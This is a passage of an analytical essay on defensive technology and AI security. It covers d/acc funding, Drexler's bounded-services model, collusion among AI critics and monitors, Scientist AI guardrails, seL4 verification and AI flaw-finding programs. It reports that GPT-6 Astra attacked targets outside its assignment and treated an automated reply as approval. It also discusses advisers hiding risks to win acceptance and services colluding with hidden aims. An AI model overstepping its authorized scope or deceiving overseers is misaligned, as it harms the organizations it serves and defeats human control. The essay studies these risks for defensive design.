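Safety is often a public good, and markets supply too little of public goods. For example, a detector that also protects people who never bought one is hard to sell at a price that reflects its value. Nielsen considers this the main problem that d/acc leaves open. He cites the makers of Covid vaccines, who captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

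The two funders most closely tied to d/acc grew out of a 2021 windfall in the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. CryptoRelief began with the immediate response to Covid, then turned to building up medical research in India. Balvi funds riskier projects against airborne disease, including cheap rapid tests, vaccines, and EPIWATCH, which looks for outbreaks in public data. Balvi requires its projects to be open source. In January 2025, Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines and said several grantees had successful businesses. These results are encouraging, but they don't measure how much harder a pandemic would be to start. Buterin also noted that the leading projects in most d/acc fields were still proprietary.

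Interest has spread beyond these two funders. In November 2024, the Ethereum conference Devcon held a one-day summit on d/acc that covered fields from biological defense to brain technology and ended with Buterin, Hanson and Dourado's *d/acc closing panel* (2024). The following March, a university center for research on AI and blockchains co-hosted another meeting, Berkeley RDI's *d/acc day @ UC Berkeley* (2025).

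Buterin has also worked on methods for distributing money without a central committee. Under quadratic funding, people make small donations and a sponsor adds to them. Each project receives a total equal to the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets 100 × 100 = $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the sponsor adds nothing. Sponsors with limited budgets scale the payments down. The method rewards broad support, but critics say it becomes a popularity contest and neglects essential work that few people notice.

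His newer method, deep funding, asks jurors to compare two projects by how much each contributed to a particular result, because people are bad at judging absolute value. In one study, participants offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them. Anyone can submit an AI model that estimates the answers for the pairs the jurors didn't compare, and the method combines the models to fit the jurors' answers as closely as possible.

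Neither method is designed to detect harm. Buterin observed that a fully neutral quadratic funding system would pay for both sides of a war. When he let people donate against a project, many of them hated the option. A fund for defensive technology would therefore need to screen projects before asking the public to choose among them, and whoever screened them would have some of the central power that d/acc tries to avoid.

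### Objections

The most common objection to favoring defensive technologies is that most technologies serve both attack and defense. Nielsen notes that many countries describe their nuclear weapons as defensive, and that a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, though that doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. He finds it clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, although that can be hard to answer too. Buterin accepts that there will be unclear cases but doesn't think they defeat the principle, just as people can value freedom while disagreeing about its boundaries. It also helps to divide a technology into parts, such as finding flaws and repairing them. These answers are good enough for choosing what to fund, since a funder can prefer the clear cases, but they would be a less satisfactory basis for bans.

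Another objection is that markets reward speed over safety, so a few grants won't change which technologies come first. Liability and public funding are partial answers. Buterin also argues that d/acc gives developers something to build and sell, whereas AI safety advocates have mostly told them to stop. Nielsen doubts that an appeal to values can overcome a shortage of safety that comes from how markets work. Liability for insecure equipment seems the most promising measure, because it could create paying customers for defense.

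Defensive work can also advance AI in general. A model trained to find flaws and write proofs may become better at programming and reasoning, which would lead to a dangerous agent sooner. Funders can limit this by preferring defenses that need no new AI, such as air filters, and by applying existing models instead of paying for more capable ones. Drexler's proposal can't avoid the problem this way, because its security services have to be superintelligent. He could reply that developers will build such systems anyway, but then defensive funding should go to using them well.

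Nielsen's most serious worry is about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and that anyone could easily make if they knew how. Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis raises the same possibility. Nielsen finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, he considers it a good start that doesn't address the main danger, and he thinks the only sensible policy would be to avoid discovering them. According to Cryptonewz, Buterin answers that openly available defenses can keep pace with attack. That may hold for threats that defenders can foresee. But spreading knowledge would increase the danger from a recipe with no known defense, and a research program that sped up biology or AI to protect people might discover one.

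## Doing security work without autonomous agents

Defenders who use AI have to decide how much freedom to give it. A system that finds and repairs flaws on its own, on any computer it can reach, is close to the kind of agent they fear. Drexler's proposal therefore depends on bounded services being able to do security work.

### Security as a set of jobs

Protecting a computer network involves finding flaws, writing fixes, checking the fixes, watching for attacks and responding to them. Writing and checking fixes are easy to bound. A fix-writing service takes a description of a flaw and the surrounding code, and returns changed code. A checking service runs the changed code and reports whether the fix works. Neither needs access to the network where people use the program.

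Continuous monitoring can be divided into separate, short tasks. A service can read one minute of activity records, estimate how likely it is that an attack is under way, and start fresh with the next minute. An attacker who spreads the work over weeks may look harmless in each minute, so the service has to pass a summary from one reading to the next. The summary gives the service a memory without giving it a goal of its own.

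Finding flaws is harder to bound, because nobody knows in advance where the search will lead. When two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. A defender's search may need just as much improvisation, but defenders can run it on a copy of the program inside an isolated computer and end it when the budget runs out. Whether a system is a unified agent depends less on how long it runs than on whether its goal outlasts the assignment and whether it can act outside the environment its users gave it.

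Responding to an attack is the hardest job to bound, because the defender has to change a live network while an opponent reacts to each change.

### Planning, choosing, acting and reviewing

Drexler's solution is to divide authority among systems and people. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, assigns four roles:

- AI systems compete to propose plans and to criticize one another's proposals.
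- People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to point out problems.
- Specialized systems carry out parts of the plan, each with a budget and a deadline.
- Other systems monitor the work and report to people, who can revise the plan.

Drexler takes this division of labor from human organizations, which build spacecraft that reach the Moon although nobody involved understands every part. His earlier essay, *The Open Agency Model*, notes that the same large model could fill every role, so a reviewer can know as much as the planner it reviews, but the planner has no power to carry out its own plan.

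People who rely on AI advice also have to worry about manipulation. Suppose developers train an adviser by rewarding it whenever its advice leads to a good result. Advice has no effect unless the client accepts it, so the adviser's expected reward is

chance of acceptance × value of the plan if accepted

Suppose an AI adviser is rewarded for a plan's value only when clients accept the plan. A plan worth 10 points that clients accept 30% of the time earns an average of 3 points, while a plan worth 6 that they accept 90% of the time earns 5.4, so training favors the worse plan. It also favors hiding a plan's risks, because this raises the chance of acceptance. In section 25 of his 2019 report, Drexler proposes rewarding the adviser for the value a plan would have if accepted, whether or not clients accept it. The better plan then scores higher, and the adviser gains nothing by influencing the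 choice. He warns that competition could still favor appealing advice over good advice, because companies do well by selling advice that clients like. A government could reduce the problem by buying security advice based on test results instead of popularity.

### One flaw from start to finish

In an invented example, hospitals exchange scans using a program with a flaw that lets an attacker take control of the server with a specially made file. Three flaw-finding services from different companies each receive the program's code, an isolated computer and eight hours to search. One reports the flaw and supplies a file that triggers it. A separate service tries the file on a clean copy of the program and confirms the report.

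Three more services each propose a fix. One fix checks each file's size before opening it, another rewrites all of the program's file-reading code, and the third turns off the exchange of large scans until a better fix is ready. Critic services then look for flaws in the proposals. One finds that the same mistake occurs in a second place, which the size check misses. Another finds that the rewritten code rejects files from older scanners.

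The hospital's security manager reviews the options, the critics' findings and the expected delays. She asks for the size check in both places now, and for the rewrite once it can read the older files. This takes her twenty minutes. An installation service, whose permissions cover only this program and expire at midnight, updates ten test machines, then a tenth of the servers, and then the rest. A monitoring service that had no part in the fix tries the harmful file on test copies of the updated program and counts failed transfers on the live servers. If more than 1% of transfers fail, the installation service restores the old version and the manager receives a report.

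Choosing among plans gives the manager little control over what they contain. Picking one of N plans conveys at most log₂ N bits about what she wants, or about 1.6 bits for three plans, while a detailed plan contains many thousands. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* calculated that even somebody who could read four billion proposals would convey only 32 bits by choosing one, and preferred repeated feedback. Twenty rounds of choosing between two revised versions convey up to 20 bits, as much as one choice among a million plans. In the hospital, the manager's request to combine two fixes gave the services more information than simply picking one would have. She still relies on the services for nearly all the details, so it matters whether the critics are honest.

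### Whether the components would collude

A service that writes fixes might have a hidden aim and leave an opening in its code, and critics with the same aim might approve that code. In section 20 of his report, Drexler argues that such collusion is fragile and that designers can prevent it. The table lists his conditions, including one about communication that he added in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, and applies them to the hospital.

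| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many have to take part | Writers, critics and monitors would all have to join |
| It succeeds even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | One honest critic can report the opening |
| Systems share histories and objectives | They differ and have opposing objectives | Different companies build them, and critics earn rewards for finding faults |
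| Any two can communicate | Information flows through a few fixed channels | Critics receive code but no messages from its writers |
| They decide repeatedly and see one another's actions | Each makes a single decision, mostly unseen | Critics keep no memory from one flaw to the next |
| All of them know these circumstances | They know little about the situation | Critics don't know who else is checking |

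These choices add little burden, because engineers who want good answers would use competing designs and independent critics anyway. Suppose five critics examine the bad fix and each has an independent 50% chance of reporting it. All five fail to report it only about 3% of the time. But if there is also a 10% chance that all five share the writer's hidden aim, the fix gets through about 13% of the time, and adding more critics of the same kind barely helps.

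Drexler also considers a worst case, in which superintelligent systems infer that others like themselves exist and cooperate with them without communicating. He argues that systems this capable would also infer that critics unlike themselves exist, and would conclude that deception was too risky.

Drexler's argument shows that designers could make collusion unlikely under the right conditions, but two of those conditions are hard to maintain in security work. A few companies build the leading models, which limits how different the critics can be. And a service that watches a network for months needs a memory and deals with the same services repeatedly. Drexler's 2019 claim that there was "no obstacle" to applying diverse AI systems to safety problems goes too far.

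Systems can also fail collectively without colluding. Another commenter on *The Open Agency Model* pointed out that companies made up of good people can still do harm, and that organizations with many parts can be very resistant to changing their goals. Defenders would therefore have to test the whole arrangement as well as each service.

### Machine speed and human decisions

In section 24 of his report, Drexler distinguishes three ways to involve people in automated AI research. They can participate in the work, guide it by setting objectives and judging results, or monitor it and intervene when something looks dangerous. Participation may delay the work, but guidance and monitoring don't have to.

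The same distinction is useful in security. If containing an intruder takes 20 actions and a person needs 15 minutes to approve each one, the approvals alone take five hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful attack on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Approving one plan that covers all 20 actions cuts the wait to 15 minutes, and approving that plan in advance removes the wait.

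Section 27 of the report supports this with examples from war and finance. Drexler expects machines to take over tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or making a fast trade, while people keep the strategic ones. A strategy that people choose slowly can still allow fast action. For example, American officials have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for an immediate counterstrike. He adds that a leader in a hurry could scan a short list of options and choose by instinct.

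Defending a network without autonomous agents means writing standing rules before an attack. For example, if a machine starts copying password files, a rule might let a service disconnect it for up to an hour and alert the person on duty. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave advice in December 2026 that fits this approach. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he told organizations to make sure they can isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running, to maintain tested backups, and to practice their response. But an attacker who learns the rules could trick a hospital into disconnecting healthy servers by making them look infected, so each rule also needs a limit on how much it may shut down at once.

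People have to make decisions within the time an attack takes, which is shrinking. The median time to break into the Zero Energy network fell by nearly two-thirds, to 15.4 hours, between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Another fall of that proportion would bring it to about 5.6 hours. One step is a weak basis for a forecast, and active defenders, which the test lacked, might slow an attack down. But AISI itself underestimated AI progress, as Engadget reports that it expected no model released in 2026 to solve the network.

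The time available to respond varies by field. An interceptor may have only seconds to stop a missile, but a disease outbreak usually develops over days or weeks, so people can make most of the decisions in biological defense.

Drexler thinks surprises that require rethinking a whole strategy at superhuman speed will be rare, especially once leaders have had superintelligent advice. This is plausible for accidents and for attacks that red teams have anticipated, but a rogue agent would look for an attack that the standing rules don't cover.

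### A predictor as a guardrail

A fast AI system that cannot pursue goals might check the actions of one that can. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI.

Developers train most current chatbots to imitate human writing and then to produce answers that people like. Scientist AI would instead learn to explain what it observes. One part, the world model, would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. Scientist AI could help scientists choose experiments, assist research on safer AI, or act as a guardrail.

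As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that each action an agent proposed would cause various harms. It would block the action if the probability exceeded a limit that people had set. In the hospital, it could check each step of the installation service or of a fast response to an intruder.

Bengio and colleagues suggest several precautions to stop the predictor from developing goals. Its training objective would not depend on how its answers affected the real world. It could also make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence, so that it could not, for instance, steer an election by predicting the winner. They argue that more computing power would make the system safer by bringing it closer to the single best solution to its training objective. They contrast this with experiments in which current models became more prone to deception when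 trained with more computing power. Their proposal is a research plan, so its safety in practice is unproven.

The limit on each action's probability of harm has to account for how many actions the guardrail checks. If a defensive agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each has a 0.01% chance of causing serious harm, the hospital can expect one serious harm a day. Reducing that to one every 1,000 days, or about three years, would require a limit of 0.00001% per action. Nobody could measure such a small probability directly, so defenders would depend heavily on the accuracy of the predictor's theories.

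A defensive action can also cause harm. Disconnecting a server might have a 5% chance of delaying someone's treatment, while leaving it connected might have a 30% chance of letting an attacker destroy patient records. A guardrail that counted only the harm from acting would block the right response, so guardrails would have to compare both choices. People would have to decide beforehand how to weigh a delayed treatment against lost records.

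Scientist AI would fit into Drexler's arrangement as a critic or monitor. An honest predictor would make collusion much harder, since one honest critic is enough to expose it. But Scientist AI only evaluates actions, so defenders would still need something else to plan and carry them out.

### The case for a defender that acts alone

Some critics of Drexler's arrangement think a unified agent has an advantage in a fight because it sees the whole network and can coordinate its responses, while separate services lose time passing information to one another. Zero Energy gives this argument some support, since the successful models combined what they had learned from different systems. Defensive services that each knew only one system might not recognize such an attack.

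Richard Ngo's doubts about dividing complex work apply here too. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he argues that somebody has to combine the services for each new task. An overseer service that did this would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out and monitor complicated plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, and thinks their real disagreement is about whether a divided overseer could compete with a unified one.

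Part of Drexler's reply is that people can divide authority without dividing knowledge. For example, a planning service can see the whole network but not change anything. He also accepts in *The Open Agency Model* that a single agent may be efficient and safe for a narrow task that needs fast decisions, such as driving a car. His arrangement fits best when a project needs many skills over a long time, such as building a factory. Fighting an intruder fits neither case neatly because it needs both fast decisions and many skills.

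Yudkowsky's argument that an AI strong enough to protect the world must itself be dangerous would apply to the planner. Separating the planner from the systems that act helps only if people and critics can tell a good plan from a harmful one. Drexler would have them reject poorly explained plans. This is reasonable when they have weeks to decide, but during an attack they might have to accept a plan they don't understand.

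The AI models that performed best in AISI's 2026 tests worked alone for many hours, so defenders who want the most capable tools will probably use agents. One risk is that agents attack targets outside their assignment. In a test published in September 2026, AISI gave models a simulated security assignment with defined targets and recorded how often they completed an attack on something else. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. After AISI clarified the permitted targets in the instructions, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked others.

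Unlike the older models, which never asked for permission, GPT-6 Astra often asked before acting and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Human approval is the main control in Drexler's arrangement, so an overworked manager who approves every request would provide as little protection as the automatic reply did.

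AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally block this behavior, and the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI reported from its own tests that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Both results could be correct if the newer model oversteps less in general but more in security work without safeguards. AISI's result is more relevant to defenders, because they want the model to do security work, and safeguards that block attacks could also interfere with legitimate testing.

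The result is a good reason for defenders to enforce an agent's limits with equipment it doesn't control, rather than rely on instructions. A flaw-finding service on a computer with no outside connection can't attack an unlisted target, even if it concludes that it has permission, unless it finds a way out. AISI recommends isolation and monitoring, but cautions that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

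### Which jobs need an agent

The table gives a judgment on each job, based on the arguments above and on the AI of 2026.

| Job | What it needs most | When | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Long, independent search | Before an attack | Isolated copy, fixed budget, no outside connection |
| Writing, checking and installing fixes | Skill | Mostly before an attack | Different systems write, check and install |
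| Watching | Speed and memory | Always | Can send alerts but change nothing |
| First response, such as disconnecting a machine | Speed | Within seconds | Only actions that people approved beforehand |
| Pursuing an intruder | Agency | During an attack | Own network only, permissions that expire, a person able to stop it |
| Restoring systems | Preparation | Planned before, done after | People choose what to restore first |
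| Choosing the strategy | Judgment | Over weeks or months | People decide among AI proposals |

Finding flaws and pursuing intruders both require a system that can work independently for hours. A system that finds flaws can work on an isolated computer with no power over anything outside it, so it can stay bounded in the sense that matters most. Pursuing an intruder also requires power over outside computers. The defender has to use that power without stopping for approval, because each step depends on what the intruder has just done, and waiting gives the intruder time to hide or spread.

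Even this job can have a bounded goal, such as removing one intruder from one network by the next morning. The attacker would also gain much less by taking over the defending agent if the agent's permissions covered only that network and expired within hours.

These limits put the defender at a disadvantage, because a rogue agent has no comparable ones. Drexler would compensate with greater resources, such as many monitoring services and many prepared responses for each attacker. Defenders can also reduce the number of intruders they have to pursue. Repairing a flaw or agreeing on a response in advance removes a decision that an agent would otherwise have to make during an attack.

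## Hardening software, biology and infrastructure before an attack

Drexler's second step is to make such repairs and agreements widely before a hostile agent appears. Defenders have made the most progress on software. Drexler thought part of the solution there already existed in seL4, an operating system whose guarantees he called unhackable.

### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system. It decides which memory and devices each program may use, so an attacker who controls the kernel controls the machine. A microkernel keeps only the functions that need this power, and leaves device drivers, file systems and most memory management to ordinary programs outside it. seL4 therefore has only about 8,700 lines of C code, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), while the Linux kernel has tens of millions of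 lines. The proof does not extend to the complicated parts outside.

The proof links several descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification describes what each operation should do. A more detailed specification, generated from a Haskell program, describes how, and the C code implements that design. The proof checker Isabelle/HOL confirms that each level does only what the level above permits. When the developers first reported the proof in *seL4*, users still had to trust the compiler, which turns C into machine code. For some processors, automatic tools now check the compiler's output.

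Further proofs show that the kernel keeps programs from changing or reading one another's data without permission. Suppose a hospital computer runs a scan viewer and the controls for a drug pump on seL4, and an attacker takes over the viewer. If the hospital has set the permissions correctly, the attacker can't reach the pump but can still alter the scans, because the viewer has permission to change them.

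The developers list what they take for granted in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- About 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel in the right state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly.
- For secrecy, no information leaks through channels that the model omits, such as how long an operation takes.

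They add that their treatment of one memory mechanism leaves some room for human error, and that no proof gives absolute guarantees about the physical world. For example, the proof does not rule out an attacker learning a password by measuring timing. The specification may also omit something users expect. The proof removes the most common kinds of programming error from the most sensitive part of the machine, which is a large gain but does not make the machine unhackable.

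### What a proof costs

An unsigned technical guide, *seL4 and capability kernels*, puts the work at about 21 person-years and the proof at about 400,000 lines. If those figures are right, each line of C needed about 46 lines of proof and nearly five hours of labor. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would need about 2,400 person-years, and probably more, because the parts of a larger program interact in more ways.

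Proof-writing suits a bounded AI service well. The service receives a theorem and returns a proof, which the proof assistant Isabelle checks, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. People still have to trust the specification, which an untrustworthy AI could make subtly too weak.

By late 2026, AI had not clearly made such proofs easy to produce. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a theorem from seL4 that language models failed to prove, even after several rounds of seeing the checker's error messages. *PROMISE* (2026) has models build proofs one step at a time, using similar existing proofs, and tests this on 223 seL4 theorems. The models in that test, such as GPT-4.1, are much weaker than the ones that broke into Zero Energy, so newer models would probably do better. But success on single theorems doesn't translate directly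 into person-years saved, because people had already written the specification for seL4 and divided the proof into manageable theorems. A new project would have to do that work as well, and any figure for the overall saving would be a guess. In June 2024, Drexler asked in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, what would follow if people could develop flawless software easily, quickly and at scale, and the question is still hypothetical.

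Some easier measures give part of the benefit. About two thirds of the records that Anthropic had published by November 2026, for flaws its models found in open-source software, concern memory errors, such as writing past the end of an allotted space. The seL4 proof rules out such errors in the kernel, and memory-safe programming languages prevent most of them without a hand-written proof. AI can help translate old programs into these languages. Other flaws require more than a memory-safe language. In wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, Anthropic's model found a way to forge the certificates that identify websites. Someone would have to specify what makes a certificate valid before a proof could rule out that flaw.

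### DARPA's contest

Most software will have no proof for years, so defenders also need to find and repair its flaws. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether AI could do this without human help in its AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025). *SoK* (2026), an academic study of the contest, explains that teams had to build systems that use language models to find and patch flaws in real C and Java projects. The organizers planted the flaws used for scoring, so they knew which ones the systems had missed.

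In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), seven systems searched 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 different planted flaws in 63 challenges and repaired 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. DARPA gives the rates as 86% and 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counted 70 planted flaws, which lowers the rates to 77% and 61%. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. A defender with only one of the seven systems would probably have found fewer flaws.

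The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C code and 12 in Java. They produced 11 repairs, all for Java, according to CyberScoop. Six flaws is a small sample, but the lack of C repairs matters because much of the software that other programs depend on, including operating-system kernels, is written in C. DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million to use their systems on important software and work with its maintainers. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

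### Giving defenders the tools first

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which let selected defenders search their own code for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview before the model's public release. The first partners, about 50 in all, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

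In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. In August, Anthropic began giving more customers the results of scans by its stronger Mythos 5, without access to the model itself (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). This is close to a service in Drexler's sense, since the customer receives a list of flaws and can't use the model for anything else.

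In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it would use its Daybreak program to expand access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards. Its researchers also found a flaw dating from 2014 in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. Google has tested open-source projects since 2016 with OSS-Fuzz, an older kind of tool that feeds programs random data to make them fail, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026).

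Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers on what happens after a flaw is found. The table compares results from DARPA's contest with the November 2, 2026 totals on Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which covers only open-source software.

| Program | Found | Confirmed | Fix written | Fix installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA final, planted flaws | 54 | 54 | 43 | Not part of the contest |
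| DARPA final, other flaws | 18 | 18 | 11 | Unknown |
| Anthropic, open-source software | 37,966 | 6,009 | 629 | Unknown |

The 37,966 candidates include anything a model suspected. Six outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. Maintainers, the people who look after a project, had received 5,087 reports and released fixes for 629, or about 12%. Anthropic notes that users may not have installed those fixes, and nobody has counted how many did.

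The 94% counted as "confirmed" also includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer decides not to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Most of the reports (3,225) went to maintainers without an outside check. The maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl, who published their verdicts, rejected 19 of 34 reports, rated six as minor and had yet to judge nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's newer scanner did much better in a test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that outside testers accepted 85 of 97 serious findings as fit to disclose, called 11 real but already known or repeated, and rejected one. The results may differ because maintainers, who know which inputs an attacker can control, apply a stricter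 standard than outside testers.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier is more skeptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, found it odd that almost nothing had been patched, and criticized the company for withholding details. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. The count is probably low because the ledger reveals most details only after a waiting period. The number of findings labeled as duplicates also rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic uses that label for repeats among its own findings, so the rise shows waste in the program and is weak evidence for VulnCheck's view that other people were finding the flaws first.

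VulnCheck attributes 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and attackers are known to have exploited only two of them. Most flaws therefore don't need urgent fixes, or at least didn't against the attackers of 2026.

### A backlog in numbers

On May 22, 2026, the security mailing list Openwall (2026) quoted the dashboard's totals as 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes. By November 2, reports had risen by 3,491 and fixes by 532, or about 650 reports and 100 fixes a month. Anthropic removed duplicates during that period, so the number of reports sent was higher.

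About 4,450 reported flaws had no fix in November. At 100 fixes a month, maintainers would have needed almost four years to clear them, even with no new reports. If half of all the reports turned out to need no repair, the work would still have taken about 19 months.

Suppose attackers get similar tools six months later, in line with the lag of four to seven months between the leading models and open-weight ones. Installing a fix takes further time. The dashboard doesn't track it, so the calculation uses 45 days, the period that the industry's disclosure convention usually leaves users to update once a fix is out. This is an allowance and not a measurement, and many organizations take longer. The number of flaws open to attack in at least some users' systems is then

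open flaws = flaws without a fix + flaws fixed within the last 45 days

| Fixes per month | Days to install | Without a fix | Fixed but not installed | Open flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 7,750 | 150 | 7,900 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 2,350 | 1,500 | 3,850 |
| 1,400 | 45 | 0 | 2,050 | 2,050 |
| 1,400 | 15 | 0 | 650 | 650 |

At the present rate of fixing, nearly all the exposure comes from flaws that have no fix yet, so installing fixes faster would hardly matter. Once maintainers can fix 1,400 flaws a month, all the exposure comes from slow installation. Spending only on writing fixes or only on installing them therefore soon stops helping. The totals overstate the danger because they cover flaws of every severity and include some invalid reports. They also leave out some 30,000 candidate flaws that nobody has reviewed, many of which an attacker with the same model could find.

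A rate of 1,400 a month is plausible. In three weeks, companies used Anthropic's Claude Security and the public model Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws. They could work this fast largely because they were changing their own code. In open-source projects, a volunteer usually has to review each change. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a report in which 11 of 23 critical projects had only one or two maintainers. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

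Writing repairs is easier than getting them accepted. At the 45 minutes per repair that DARPA's finalists needed, 1,400 repairs would take 1,050 hours of machine time. In *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, says the tricky step is working with existing projects, because open source has always run on relationships of trust. A maintainer who accepts a stranger's code takes responsibility for it, and an attacker could offer a "repair" that contains a new flaw.

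Anthropic's response in October 2026 moved some of the work to the maintainers. Its OSS Scanner sends them reports straight from the model, with steps to reproduce each flaw and sometimes a proposed fix. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that human checking had become the bottleneck. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports were as good as people's and sometimes better, especially when they included a working attack, which an engineer could verify at once. But the service is meant for teams that already keep up with serious reports, so the most understaffed projects gain little. They would benefit more from paid maintainers and independent services that test proposed fixes.

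### Whether a fix helps attackers

A repair to an open-source program shows where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the old and new versions, and AI makes the comparison quick. The problem is worst when a project repairs its newest code first and only later copies the repair into the versions people run. Roi Nisimi, a security researcher, searches for these gaps. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) notes that such a search used to be very hard and is now very easy. In the calculation above, an attacker would start with flaws that have been fixed but whose fixes have not been installed, because the fixes show where to look.

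One reply is that secrecy protects users less and less. If an attacker's model can find the flaw in the old code anyway, hiding the fix only keeps users exposed for longer. VulnCheck raised the same worry in June 2026 about Anthropic's backlog of unreported flaws, asking how many of them attackers would find and exploit before Anthropic reported them. This reply is strong when attackers have equal tools, but while defenders are ahead, a published fix can still reveal a flaw that attackers couldn't have found themselves.

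Coordinated disclosure uses that lead. The finder tells the maintainers privately and usually publishes after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. Anthropic also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets outsiders confirm later that the company knew of it. This schedule dates from when working out an attack from a fix took skill and patience. Now that AI can do that work, 45 days is too long to leave computers exposed to the internet unpatched, and projects should release fixes for all supported versions at once.

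The other response is to rely less on any single fix. When the PHP flaw became public in October 2026, the National Security Agency and the FBI told users to patch their systems or take them offline, according to IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance*. In the same article, Vlad Korsunsky of the security company Tenable said he would patch internet-facing systems first, while a system behind five firewalls in a test environment could wait. Requiring a second proof of identity at login and dividing a network into separate parts also limit what an attacker gains from an unpatched flaw.

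The objection is a good reason to prepare to install a fix before publishing it. It doesn't justify leaving flaws unrepaired, because a rogue agent that can read code well enough to work out a flaw from its fix can probably find many of the flaws without one.

### Biological defenses

In biology, AI does little for the slowest steps. Four defenses differ in what holds them back.

**Screening DNA orders.** Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms. AI could help them recognize sequences that have been rewritten to look harmless while keeping their function. It could also examine a customer's orders together, since each may look harmless alone. Governments still have to require screening, because an attacker will choose a supplier that doesn't screen. Someone who owns a machine that makes DNA doesn't need a supplier, so the machine itself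 would have to screen sequences.

**Early detection.** AI can search genetic material from wastewater or hospital samples for new pathogens. Somebody must collect the samples and pay for the sequencing week after week, including in years without an outbreak. If infections double every three days, a warning nine days earlier arrives when there are one eighth as many infections.

Cleaning indoor air with filters and ventilation needs no advance in AI, but building owners have to buy, install and maintain the equipment. Regulators could speed this up by setting air quality standards for schools, hospitals and offices, as they do for drinking water.

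**Protective equipment.** Factory output limits supply. If a country needs reusable masks for ten million essential workers and its factories make 50,000 a day, production takes 200 days. That is far too long if production starts during an outbreak, but building the stockpile over two years would require fewer than 14,000 masks a day. Better designs would help only if factories could make them quickly.

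Vaccines and drugs also have to wait for trials and manufacturing. Regulators can agree on trial rules before an attack, and governments can pay manufacturers to keep spare capacity.

### Power and water

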